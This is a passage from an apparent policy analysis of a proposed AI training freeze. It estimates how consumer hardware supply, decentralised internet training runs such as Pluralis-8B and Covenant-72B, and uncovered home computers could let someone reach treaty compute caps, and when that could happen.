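Consumers now get less computing for their money. Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026) gives an example from the research firm Omdia. The parts for a PC that sold for $699 in early 2025 cost $435 then and $699 by the third quarter of 2026. Memory and storage accounted for $224 of the $264 increase, and the processor's share of the parts cost fell from 30% to 21%. A dollar spent on these parts thus bought 38% less processing speed than it had a year and a half earlier.

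PC shipments in that quarter were 20% lower than a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026), partly because sellers had stocked up early. The total computing power of the PCs shipped probably fell by less. Gartner (2026), another research firm, expects the shortage to concentrate demand on premium devices and entry-level PCs to disappear by 2028, and entry-level PCs add the least computing power per machine.

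Graphics cards have also become much more expensive, as Hively (2026) describes in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. According to unnamed sources cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026), Nvidia planned to release no new gaming chip in 2026, for the first time in nearly thirty years, to save memory for AI chips. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* mentions reports that Nvidia might cut its production of gaming chips by up to 40%, but manufacturers shipped only 6.6% fewer desktop cards in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. So far the shortage seems to have raised prices and delayed new models more than it has reduced the number of cards.

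The uncovered stock is therefore probably growing more slowly now than it has historically. If a freeze ended the shortage, the stock could catch up somewhat.

### How far demand for AI chips would fall

Most of the proposed treaties would permit inference, which means running models that have already been trained. The regime in *The Closing Window*, for example, would let companies keep selling access to all existing models. Frontier training probably accounts for less than half of current AI computing, because the five best-equipped developers have less than half of all AI compute and use part of it to serve customers.

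Chip purchases could still fall much further than chip use. Companies bought roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and most of these added to the total rather than replacing old chips. If companies kept 50 million running during a freeze and replaced each one after five years, they would need about 10 million a year, a third of what they bought in 2026. They would need fewer at first because most of the chips are still new. But businesses might keep finding more work for existing models, and purchases would then fall by less.

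Growth also depends on the level of the cap. If a treaty froze training at the frontier of late 2026, developers could repeat runs of that size without limit, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would end nearly all large-scale training. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires operators to power off AI hardware if available methods cannot verify that nobody is using it for prohibited work. If that happened widely, most demand for inference chips would disappear too. The strictest treaties would therefore free the most factory capacity for gaming cards and home computers.

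### Less money for better chips

AI companies now provide most of the chip industry's growth. Goldman Sachs expects the largest data-centre operators to spend $750 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *From iPads to XBoxes, Device Prices Soar as AI Hoards Memory Chips*. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to late October 2026, 93% of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If Nvidia lost that data-centre revenue, sales to gamers could not replace it. A year earlier, its gaming and consumer business brought in $4.3 billion and its data-centre business $51.2 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*.

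With less revenue, manufacturers would probably postpone new factories and new production processes that make transistors smaller. Consumers would not see the effect for years, because processes close to completion when the freeze began would still go into use, and phone makers would still want them. Later processes would be less certain to follow, since each generation costs more to develop than the last.

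Transistors would also become harder to shrink even without a treaty. Each new process needs more expensive machines and more production steps, so smaller transistors no longer bring the savings they once did. The circuits that store data on a chip have almost stopped shrinking. Matrix units and shorter number formats have made up for some of this, but the formats can't keep getting shorter because a number needs at least a few bits. These limits are a reason to expect slower growth than from 2006 to 2021, whatever happens to AI spending.

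A completely different way of making chips could get around these limits, but it is unlikely to arrive in time. *The Closing Window* notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep gaming cards weak at AI work. If a cheap gaming card could do the job of a data-centre chip, some of Nvidia's best customers would buy it instead. The company therefore gives gaming cards much less memory than the professional cards it builds around the same chips. It would still have this reason during a freeze as long as inference remained a large business, and governments might add legal limits. If demand for AI chips collapsed, however, Nvidia would depend on consumers again, and good AI performance at home could become a selling point.

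### Production controls and retired chips in the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to track every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. Production would have to stop wherever they could not do this. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The limit would allow only the replacement of old chips and modest expansion, so that no country could stockpile enough hardware to leave the treaty and quickly build a superintelligence.

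Members could trade AI chips among themselves with a presumption of approval, but any sale of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's consensus. The draft leaves equipment for other chips unrestricted between members. The same lithography machines can print patterns for AI chips, phone processors and gaming chips, so a strict reading of the draft could delay new chip factories of every kind. Scher and colleagues expect relatively small spillovers because inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart. This is a good argument about chips, but it leaves open how the council would treat machines that can make several kinds.

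The effect on gaming cards depends on how a future annex narrows the draft's broad definition of an AI chip. The commentary suggests that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix units, and gaming cards have only the matrix units. The annex seems unlikely to count gaming cards as AI chips, because the drafters want to leave ordinary consumers alone. If it did, every new card would have to go to a declared facility, so shops could no longer sell them and the uncovered stock would shrink as old cards failed.

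If gaming cards remain exempt, the production controls could increase their supply. A limit on AI chips would leave factories with spare capacity, and nothing in the draft prevents them from using it for gaming chips. Scher and colleagues also discuss banning all new AI chips if inspectors could not prevent smuggling. That ban would free even more capacity.

Under Article V, a broken, surplus or decommissioned AI chip would continue to count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision, which would prevent them from reporting a chip as scrapped and then selling it. They would also need permission to resell or salvage parts, and they could not split a large cluster into small sets to escape the rules.

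These provisions matter because the stock of AI chips is so large. Most of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 were sold in 2025 and 2026. With a five-year service life, they would retire around 2030 and 2031. If a tenth of them escaped destruction and ended up in small private sets, they would add 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents to the uncovered stock, which by then would be perhaps 25 to 30 million. That would be a one-time increase of about a sixth, in the hardware best suited to training. Without supervised destruction, much more than a tenth could escape.

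### How quickly capacity would return to consumers

Memory factories built for the AI boom would keep running after a freeze began, because their owners have already paid for them and would sell memory as long as the price covered the running costs. The owners would have little reason to avoid making ordinary memory, which has become very profitable. An analyst quoted in *From PlayStations to smartphones, how the AI-induced RAM shortage might affect you* (Combs, 2026) said that by late 2025 the margins on general-purpose DRAM had overtaken those on high-bandwidth memory for the first time. Nvidia had reportedly finished designing an improved series of gaming cards before it gave priority to AI chips, so better cards might reach shops soon after memory became available.

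Existing contracts would slow the change. Multiyear agreements and fixed AI orders take up about half of memory capacity, according to IDC's December forecast, reported in Windows Central's *RAM costs have "decapitated" the low-end PC market* (2026). IDC does not expect prices to stabilise before the second half of 2028, and doubts that they would fall soon even if the AI boom cooled. Nvidia alone has $390 billion in supply commitments, of which $203 billion falls due in the year to January 2028. Burke, Williams and Thang argue in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (2026) that such agreements have suppressed the old cycle in which memory shortages ended in gluts and low prices.

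Jason Chen, the chief executive of the PC maker Acer, is more optimistic. He expects PC prices to fall by late 2027 as Chinese memory factories start production, and says that memory makers exaggerate the shortage to protect their margins. Acer and the memory makers both have products to sell, so IDC's later date seems the safer guide. But IDC was considering a slowdown in demand, and a treaty would cut demand much more abruptly. AI companies would try to cancel or resell memory they had ordered but no longer needed. Consumers might then see lower prices one to three years after the freeze began, though that is a guess.

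Demand for home devices that run AI models could also rise. During a freeze, the best models in data centres wouldn't improve much, so a downloaded model would no longer fall far behind them within months, and a machine to run it would be a better investment. Manufacturers are already preparing for this market. HotHardware's *PC Market Braces For Pricing Volatility As Memory Shortage Extends To 2027* (2026) describes Nvidia's RTX Spark, a PC chip designed for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users).

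Marketing has so far driven sales of "AI PCs" more than useful software has. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) points out that local AI needs a lot of memory just when manufacturers are putting less into their devices. A freeze that lowered memory prices would remove that obstacle. It would not necessarily increase the stock's total speed much, because people who run models at home often need more memory before they need more FLOP/s.

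### Three scenarios for a freeze

Each scenario below combines a growth rate for price-performance with one for consumer spending, both averaged over the first ten years of a freeze.

| Scenario | Price-performance | Consumer spending | Growth of the stock | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | +15% a year | −4% a year | About 10% a year | 2.6-fold |
| Central | +25% a year | Flat | About 25% a year | 9-fold |
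| Fast | +40% a year | +4% a year | About 45% a year | 41-fold |

All of these rates are judgements, because no freeze has ever taken place. Past measurements only help to keep them within reason.

In the slow scenario, the loss of AI revenue delays new chipmaking processes, equipment approvals are slow, memory stays expensive, and manufacturers or governments keep AI performance on gaming cards low. The assumed improvement of 15% a year is slightly below the slowest older estimate, which works out to about 17% a year. The assumed fall in spending matches the average decline in graphics card sales since 2007, which is 4% a year.

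The central scenario assumes that consumers spend as much as before and that inference continues to support a large AI chip industry, though a smaller one than today's. Better chips alone improve price-performance by about 20% a year, well below the historical 33%, because shrinking transistors is harder and less money is available for it. Falling memory prices account for most of the remaining improvement. Parts for Omdia's example PC now cost 61% more than in early 2025, and if that increase disappeared over ten years, price-performance would improve by about an extra 5% a year.

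In the fast scenario, chips keep improving at the historical 33% a year and memory prices return fully to their old level, which together give 40% a year. Demand for local AI devices raises spending by 4% a year, bringing growth to 45%, equal to the highest historical estimate for the stock. If the destruction of retired AI chips were poorly supervised, those chips would also add to the stock, causing a jump around 2030 rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

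Growth would be uneven in every scenario. In the central and fast scenarios, memory contracts would probably hold growth below its average for the first year or two. In the slow scenario, growth could be faster than average in the early years as owners replaced their old cards. If cards had improved by 30% a year until the freeze, these replacements would leave the stock about 30% larger after five years than steady growth of 10% implies. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about today's stock.

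## How much of the uncovered hardware could serve a single training run?

A single training run could probably use about 0.001% of the uncovered stock's rated speed, though anything from 0.0001% to 0.1% is plausible. At the end of 2026, the central estimate equals 100 H100s running at full speed, out of a stock of about 10 million H100-equivalents. The share is small because the stock includes every gaming card and phone, and most of their owners would never take part. The machines of those who did would have little memory and slow connections, and would be available only at irregular hours.

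The usable share is the product of five fractions:

usable share = access × memory × network × time × synchronisation

Access is the share of the stock's rated speed that one actor can control. Memory is the fraction of that speed in devices with enough memory for training. Network is the fraction of their rated speed that those devices deliver over the internet, after the losses that occur in any training run. Time is the fraction of the day when the devices are switched on and free. Synchronisation is the value of work done by machines that seldom exchange results, relative to the same amount of work in a data centre.

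The last fraction affects the model's quality more than whether the run is legal. Inspectors would count every FLOP whether or not it improved the model, so even an inefficient run of 10^24 FLOP would break the MIRI cap. A pool of home computers could therefore break the cap somewhat earlier than the usable share suggests, but the resulting model would be weaker.

### How many machines one actor could command

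The best precedent is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, for drug research. It peaked in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic drew many new volunteers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. If the GPU stock grew by 30% a year until AI Impacts' estimate for early 2023, it was about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the spring of 2020, and Folding@home was using about 0.13% of it at its peak. That share already accounts for both how much hardware was available to the project and how much of the time it ran, because it counts only machines that were running.

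Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, running at its peak speed, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the MIRI cap. This is a high estimate for a volunteer training run. Protein simulations split into jobs that one machine can finish alone, so small memories and slow connections did little to reduce Folding@home's output. The project was also legal and had a popular cause. Inspectors would probably notice if a project that broke a treaty advertised for members.

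### Memory and network speed

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself and the values used to update it. A run at the MIRI cap would suit a model of roughly 90 billion parameters, which would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Most gaming cards have 8 to 16 gigabytes.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, has shown that this limit is not absolute. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how the company trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, over the internet in 40 days. Contributors connected 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and each machine held only one part of the model. Dividing the model this way reduces the memory each machine needs, but the machines must constantly exchange intermediate results over the network. This is less of a problem for larger models than one might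 expect, because when a model's layers become wider, the traffic between its parts grows in proportion to the width, while the computation grows with the square of the width.

Even so, about half of the stock's computing speed is in phones, consoles, integrated graphics and server processors, which are poorly suited to training, and many older gaming cards have too little memory. People who volunteered for a training project would probably own better hardware than average, so 50% seems a fair guess for the fraction with enough memory.

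Slow internet connections are a harder problem. In a data centre, chips update one another several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 Mbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that home machines would take 5,000 years to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) if they exchanged complete updates after every step. Researchers have since cut the traffic a hundredfold or more, mainly by letting machines train for longer between exchanges and compressing what they send.

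Pluralis-8B gives the best measurement of what remains after these savings. Avraham and colleagues report that the pool processed 4.2 tokens (fragments of text) per trillion FLOP of pooled capacity. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so processing 4.2 tokens with this model took 217 billion FLOP. The machines therefore delivered about 22% of their rated speed. The same calculation gives 34% for the data-centre H100s that the team used as a comparison.

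But most homes could not have joined that run. The team admitted only machines that met its requirements, which included a 200 Mbit/s connection because it had found that synchronisation failed more often on slower ones. If half of the otherwise suitable machines had connections that were too slow, and the other half delivered 22%, the network fraction would be about 10%. The true proportion of slow connections might well be higher, but it should fall as home internet improves.

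### Idle hours and rare synchronisation

Nobody seems to have measured how long home machines with good graphics cards are on and free for other work. During the 40-day Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times, about twice per contributing machine, and left 607 times. The system kept running throughout, so irregular hours slow a project but need not stop it. A time fraction of 40%, or a little under ten hours a day, is an assumption, probably too high for a gaming PC in family use and too low for an enthusiast's second machine.

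The synchronisation loss arises because machines that train separately for a while end up with different versions of the model, and averaging the versions loses some of what each has learned. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one group of machines to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

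Nobody has tested that extrapolation, which goes more than a thousandfold beyond the data. The Pluralis run is a reason to think it is too pessimistic, because the run's error in predicting text stayed close to that of a centralised reference run throughout. But the run also divided one model among machines as well as averaging copies, so its success does not show how thousands of separate copies would behave. A fraction of 50% is a compromise between almost no loss and a sixfold loss.

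### What decentralised projects have trained

Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish community projects that train over the internet from training by one large company across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of the company kind, using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be a covered cluster under any of the proposed treaties, so only the community projects are relevant to uncovered hardware.

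The table lists the main documented runs. The FLOP figures follow from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
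| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 groups of at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

All four runs exceed the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and none reaches its cap of 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about half of that cap. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but it did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning. The two teams used different data and training recipes, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet did not ruin the model.

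The network problem has also eased quickly for well-equipped participants. Covenant-72B's machines spent 94.5% of their time computing and the rest exchanging results. Lidin and colleagues report about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size. These percentages reflect only time lost to waiting, so they cannot be compared directly with the 22% of rated speed in the Pluralis run.

Covenant-72B's participants each used eight B200s, not home hardware. A B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so each participant had 20 H100-equivalents and would have exceeded the MIRI limit of 16 alone. Pluralis-8B, the largest documented run that relied mainly on consumer GPUs, used 1/18 as much computation as Covenant-72B and about 1/40 of the MIRI training cap. Over its 40 days, its pooled hardware averaged 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work, equal to the full rated speed of seven or eight H100s.

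Post-training suits scattered machines better. Much of it now consists of having a model attempt problems and reinforcing its successful attempts. The machines that generate the attempts seldom have to communicate, and the copy of the model they need can be slightly out of date. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI. Home hardware could therefore breach MIRI's lower cap on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, more easily than the share of it usable for a full training run suggests.

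### Epoch AI's forecast

The compute used in decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or twentyfold a year, while that used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue. It thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade.

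The forecast is based on two existing networks, with Folding@home as the lower comparison and Bitcoin as the higher one. Bitcoin miners have invested about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI data centre, in machines that earn them money. On that basis, decentralised networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their late 2025 size. If training also took longer, they could complete runs of very roughly 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The rapid growth could last another three to six years.

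The documented runs have grown more slowly since then. The largest run became eight times as big in the roughly 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. The forecast describes what could happen without a treaty. It is too high for uncovered hardware under one because it includes AI chips in small data centres, many of which a treaty would cover, and assumes that the networks can recruit and pay their members openly.

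### Buying gaming cards in bulk

An actor with money could buy cards instead of recruiting their owners. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this option for Chinese buyers who cannot legally obtain the best AI chips. It simulates three scenarios up to 2035, with different budgets and export rules, and finds that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better enforcement would cut that number to about a third.

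A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offers three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But when training large models, data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. IAPS expects the gap to widen mainly because data-centre GPUs are improving faster.

A gaming card with a tenth of an AI chip's price and a third of its speed would do about three times as much training per dollar. This figure excludes the cost of the servers, space, power and engineers needed to run three times as many cards. Nvidia's driver licence also forbids the use of many gaming cards in data centres, and data-centre buyers get little support if something fails. Companies that can buy AI chips have therefore seen little reason to use gaming cards instead.

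The threefold gap should not be deducted in full from the usable share. The price and value figures together imply that a gaming card has at most 30% to 60% of a data-centre GPU's rated speed. Most of the gap is therefore a difference in rated speed, which a count in H100-equivalents already includes. The rest comes from slower memory and other practical losses. If the rest grows by 2035, it will offset some of the gain from faster home connections, so keeping the usable share constant over time is reasonable.

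The cards in the study would also be together in a data centre, with fast links between them, so the simulated stockpile could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a treaty, the stockpile would be a very conspicuous covered cluster. It would count as uncovered only if its owner hid it from inspectors.

### A range for the usable share

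The low and central cases below are pools of volunteers' machines and differ only in how many people join. In the high case, an organisation has bought about 1% of the stock, chosen cards with enough memory, connected them well and kept them running most of the time, without inspectors finding them.

| Fraction | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Memory | 50% | 50% | 90% |
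| Network | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Time | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Synchronisation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usable share | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| H100s at full speed, end of 2026 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Data centres run at perhaps a third of their rated speed, so the central case is equivalent to a facility with about 300 H100s, with a range of 30 to 30,000. The low case is close to what Pluralis has already achieved. The central case assumes that about 0.04% of the stock is in use at any time, a third of Folding@home's record. If participation matched that record and the other central fractions stayed the same, the usable share would be about 0.003%, so volunteers alone seem unlikely to get near the high case.

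Access is by far the most uncertain of the five fractions, because it depends on how many people would join an illegal project or how much hardware a determined buyer could conceal. The size of the stock is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, while the usable share spans a factor of a thousand. Better data on gaming card sales would therefore do little to narrow estimates of when uncovered hardware could match a capped run.

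### The dispute over distributed training

Researchers disagree about how much this threatens a treaty. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose tamper-resistant processors that would monitor AI chips or enforce rules on them. They think it is unlikely to ever be feasible to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, so they would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They also doubt that enough consumer GPUs exist for one actor to stockpile, and they expect intelligence agencies to notice a state or large company that tried.

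MIRI's researchers are more worried. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could secretly combine several facilities of, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. *The Closing Window* lists distributed training among the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training weakens limits based on cluster size.

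Part of the disagreement arises because Aarne and Petrie are writing about home computers, while the MIRI papers are mainly about AI chips in small sets. Those chips have ample memory and usually run day and night on good connections. With a memory fraction of 100%, a network fraction of 30% and a time fraction of 90%, they would contribute over ten times as much per unit of rated speed as machines in a volunteer pool. If 1% of all AI chips were in sets too small to declare, they would add nearly as much usable speed as all the gaming cards, phones and other devices together, even with the same 0.1% access. The AI chips also have far fewer owners, so access could easily be higher.

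The two sides also define success differently. By "very powerful", Aarne and Petrie mean powerful compared with the best models of the time. They argue that companies with more hardware will always be ahead and can use their better models to defend against weaker ones, so a treaty only has to govern a moving frontier. The record supports them on this, because Pluralis-8B took nearly 40,000 times less computation than a frontier run in late 2026. But a freeze would stop the frontier from moving, and more chips in data centres would not by themselves raise the danger level. For a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, it matters more that a group of strangers has already trained a model with half that amount.

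Restrictions on distributed training research, like those in the MIRI draft, would slow further gains in the network and synchronisation fractions, but they could not undo the gains so far because the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are public.

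## When could uncovered hardware match a capped run?

A pool of uncovered home computers training one model for a year could already match a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, but it would not match the largest known training run until about 2050. These are central estimates that assume algorithms stop improving. The 2050 date could move up to the next few years if someone secretly gathered a large part of the world's gaming cards, or back into the next century if few people took part and hardware improved slowly.

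### Calculating the crossing date

Let S be the speed of the uncovered stock today, in FLOP/s, and u the usable share, so that a single run has a speed of S × u. If the run lasts L seconds, it completes S × u × L FLOP. The stock grows by a factor of g each year, so after t years the same kind of pool could complete S × u × L × g^t FLOP. The crossing date comes when that equals the cap, C:

S u L g^t = C

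Solving for t gives

t = ln(C / (S u L)) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction C / (S u L) is the gap, meaning how many times too slow the pool is today. Dividing its logarithm by ln g gives the number of years of growth that would close it. With growth of 25% a year, for example, a tenfold gap takes 2.30 ÷ 0.223, or 10.3 years.

If the pool can already complete the run in the time allowed, the gap is less than one and t is negative. A negative t means only that the pool has spare capacity. A value of −5 doesn't mean someone could have done the run five years ago, because methods for training over the internet were much worse then and the usable share was lower.

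The formula gives the date when the pool is fast enough to begin the run, so the finished model arrives up to L later. It also ignores devices that join after the run starts. In a year-long run with 25% annual growth in the pool, those devices would add about 12% to the total compute. That would bring the date forward by half a year, which is far less than the uncertainty in the other inputs.

The central case below assumes a one-year run (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) and uses the earlier estimates of 10^22 FLOP/s for S at the end of 2026, 0.001% for u, and 25% a year for growth. A pool of this size would complete 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in its first year. Better algorithms for training over slow connections would raise the usable share, so holding algorithms fixed also keeps that share fixed.

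### The largest undeclared cluster

An owner who obeys the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft has 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s at full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, the same two years that Scher and colleagues give. At 40% of that speed, it would take five years. Even a two-year training run would be longer than any before it, according to MIRI, and inspectors might notice it.

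This delay does not shrink as chips improve, because the treaty sets the limit in FLOP/s. A legal cluster could be no faster in 2040 than in 2026, so its owner would gain no speed by waiting for better chips. In the formula, g is 1 and ln g is zero, so a cluster that is too slow today never reaches a crossing date.

The price would fall, however. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumes that AI hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. If the price of a given computing speed fell as quickly, hardware as fast as 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost $100,000 in 2030 and $20,000 in 2035. If price-performance instead improved by 25% a year, as in the central freeze scenario, the same speed would cost about $54,000 in 2035. At that price, many more people could own a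 cluster at the limit, and inspectors would have more places to check.

The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limit. Its director could do so immediately if waiting posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

The limit gives much less protection against post-training. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would reach the draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full rated speed, or six months at 40%. Neither is an unusual length for a project. Anyone with a legal cluster could therefore make a prohibited modification to a published model without getting more chips, and only the law and inspectors could prevent it.

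### A single household card

The best gaming cards are still far below the limit. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, released in early 2025, at 209.5 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 990 trillion for the H100 on the same measure. (Nvidia's higher figures for the card, up to 3,352 trillion, are for 4-bit arithmetic and assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.) Sixteen H100s are 76 times as fast as one RTX 5090, which would need about 150 years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

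At 30% annual growth, the historical rate for the stock, a single card would match the largest undeclared cluster in about 16.5 years. At the central freeze rate of 25%, it would take 19 years.

Even this may be too fast, judging by recent cards. The top card improved by about 28% a year between 2020 and early 2025, but most of that gain came between the RTX 3090 of 2020, which reached 71.2 trillion FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 of 2022, which reached 165.2 trillion. The RTX 5090, released more than two years after the 4090, is only 27% faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* points out that Nvidia made it on the same manufacturing process as the 4090, with a chip 22% larger.

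Each of these cards also draws more power than the last, from 350 watts for the RTX 3090 to 575 for the RTX 5090, so speed per watt rose by only about 14% a year. If households accepted no more than 575 watts per card and efficiency kept improving at that pace, it would take 32 years for a single card to match 16 H100s. Memory is also an obstacle, since it grew from 24 to 32 gigabytes between 2020 and 2025 and a model suited to a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 47 times as much.

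A card that fast would be a problem for the treaty even if its owner never trained anything. It would reach the threshold for a covered cluster by itself, so the technical body would have to raise the limit, exempt gaming hardware or require gamers to declare their computers. This could happen sooner than the calculation above suggests, because the draft's formula for rating chips does not specify how precisely a chip must add up the results of its multiplications. The RTX 5090 runs twice as fast when it keeps its sums in 16 bits rather than 32. If inspectors rated the card in that mode, 38 cards would reach the limit instead of 76, and with 30% annual growth a single card would reach it in 14 years.

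### The pooled stock

A pool with the central values would reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days. It would break the legal cap in half that time, because the cap also counts wasted operations. So if enough owners took part, uncovered hardware could already exceed MIRI's cap when a treaty with that cap began.

That condition is demanding, because an illegal project would need a third of Folding@home's record participation. In the low case, with a usable share of 0.0001%, the pool would take a little over three years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 25% growth, the pool would be large enough by early 2032 to do so within a year.

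The table gives the number of years from the end of 2026 until a one-year run could match each cap, with the usable share at 0.001%.

| Training cap | Slow freeze (10% growth) | Central freeze (25%) | Fast freeze (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Already | Already | Already |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 36 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 53 years | 23 years | 14 years |
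| 10^27 FLOP | 60 years | 26 years | 15 years |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 77 years | 33 years | 20 years |

In the central scenario, raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would move the crossing date to early 2032, and raising it to 10^26 would move the date to 2042. Each further tenfold increase would add ten years.

The longer waits are much less reliable than the shorter ones. The three growth rates are averages for the first decade of a freeze, and nobody has good reason to expect any of them to hold for fifty years. Even the central figure for a cap of 10^27 assumes the uncovered stock becomes more than 300 times as fast as it is now, and limits on transistors or household electricity could stop growth well before that. A wait of more than about thirty years is best read as "not in the next few decades".

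A rougher calculation gives earlier dates for the high caps. AI Impacts estimated total capacity at 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2023. If 0.1% of those devices took part and delivered 10% of their rated speed, they would complete 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. With 30% annual growth, their annual output would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP after 14 years, in 2037, and 5 × 10^27 after 23 years, in 2046. At the same growth rate, the central values in this section give dates nine years later, entirely because they assume a usable share one-tenth as large. The rougher calculation has a higher share because it ignores small memories, idle hours and synchronisation losses.

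### Why a freeze at the frontier needs a range

A treaty that froze training at the present frontier would need a figure for the largest run so far, but no research institute has published a measured estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. As of September 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's records was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure is a reasonable lower end for the range.

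Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 to the end of 2026 gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is a reasonable upper estimate.

Judging by the size of data centres, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP was possible in 2026, but it would have occupied one of the world's largest for months. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, it would complete 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the future of AI scaling, describes a site for OpenAI in Abilene with a planned speed of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, about 1.5 times that of the Amazon site.

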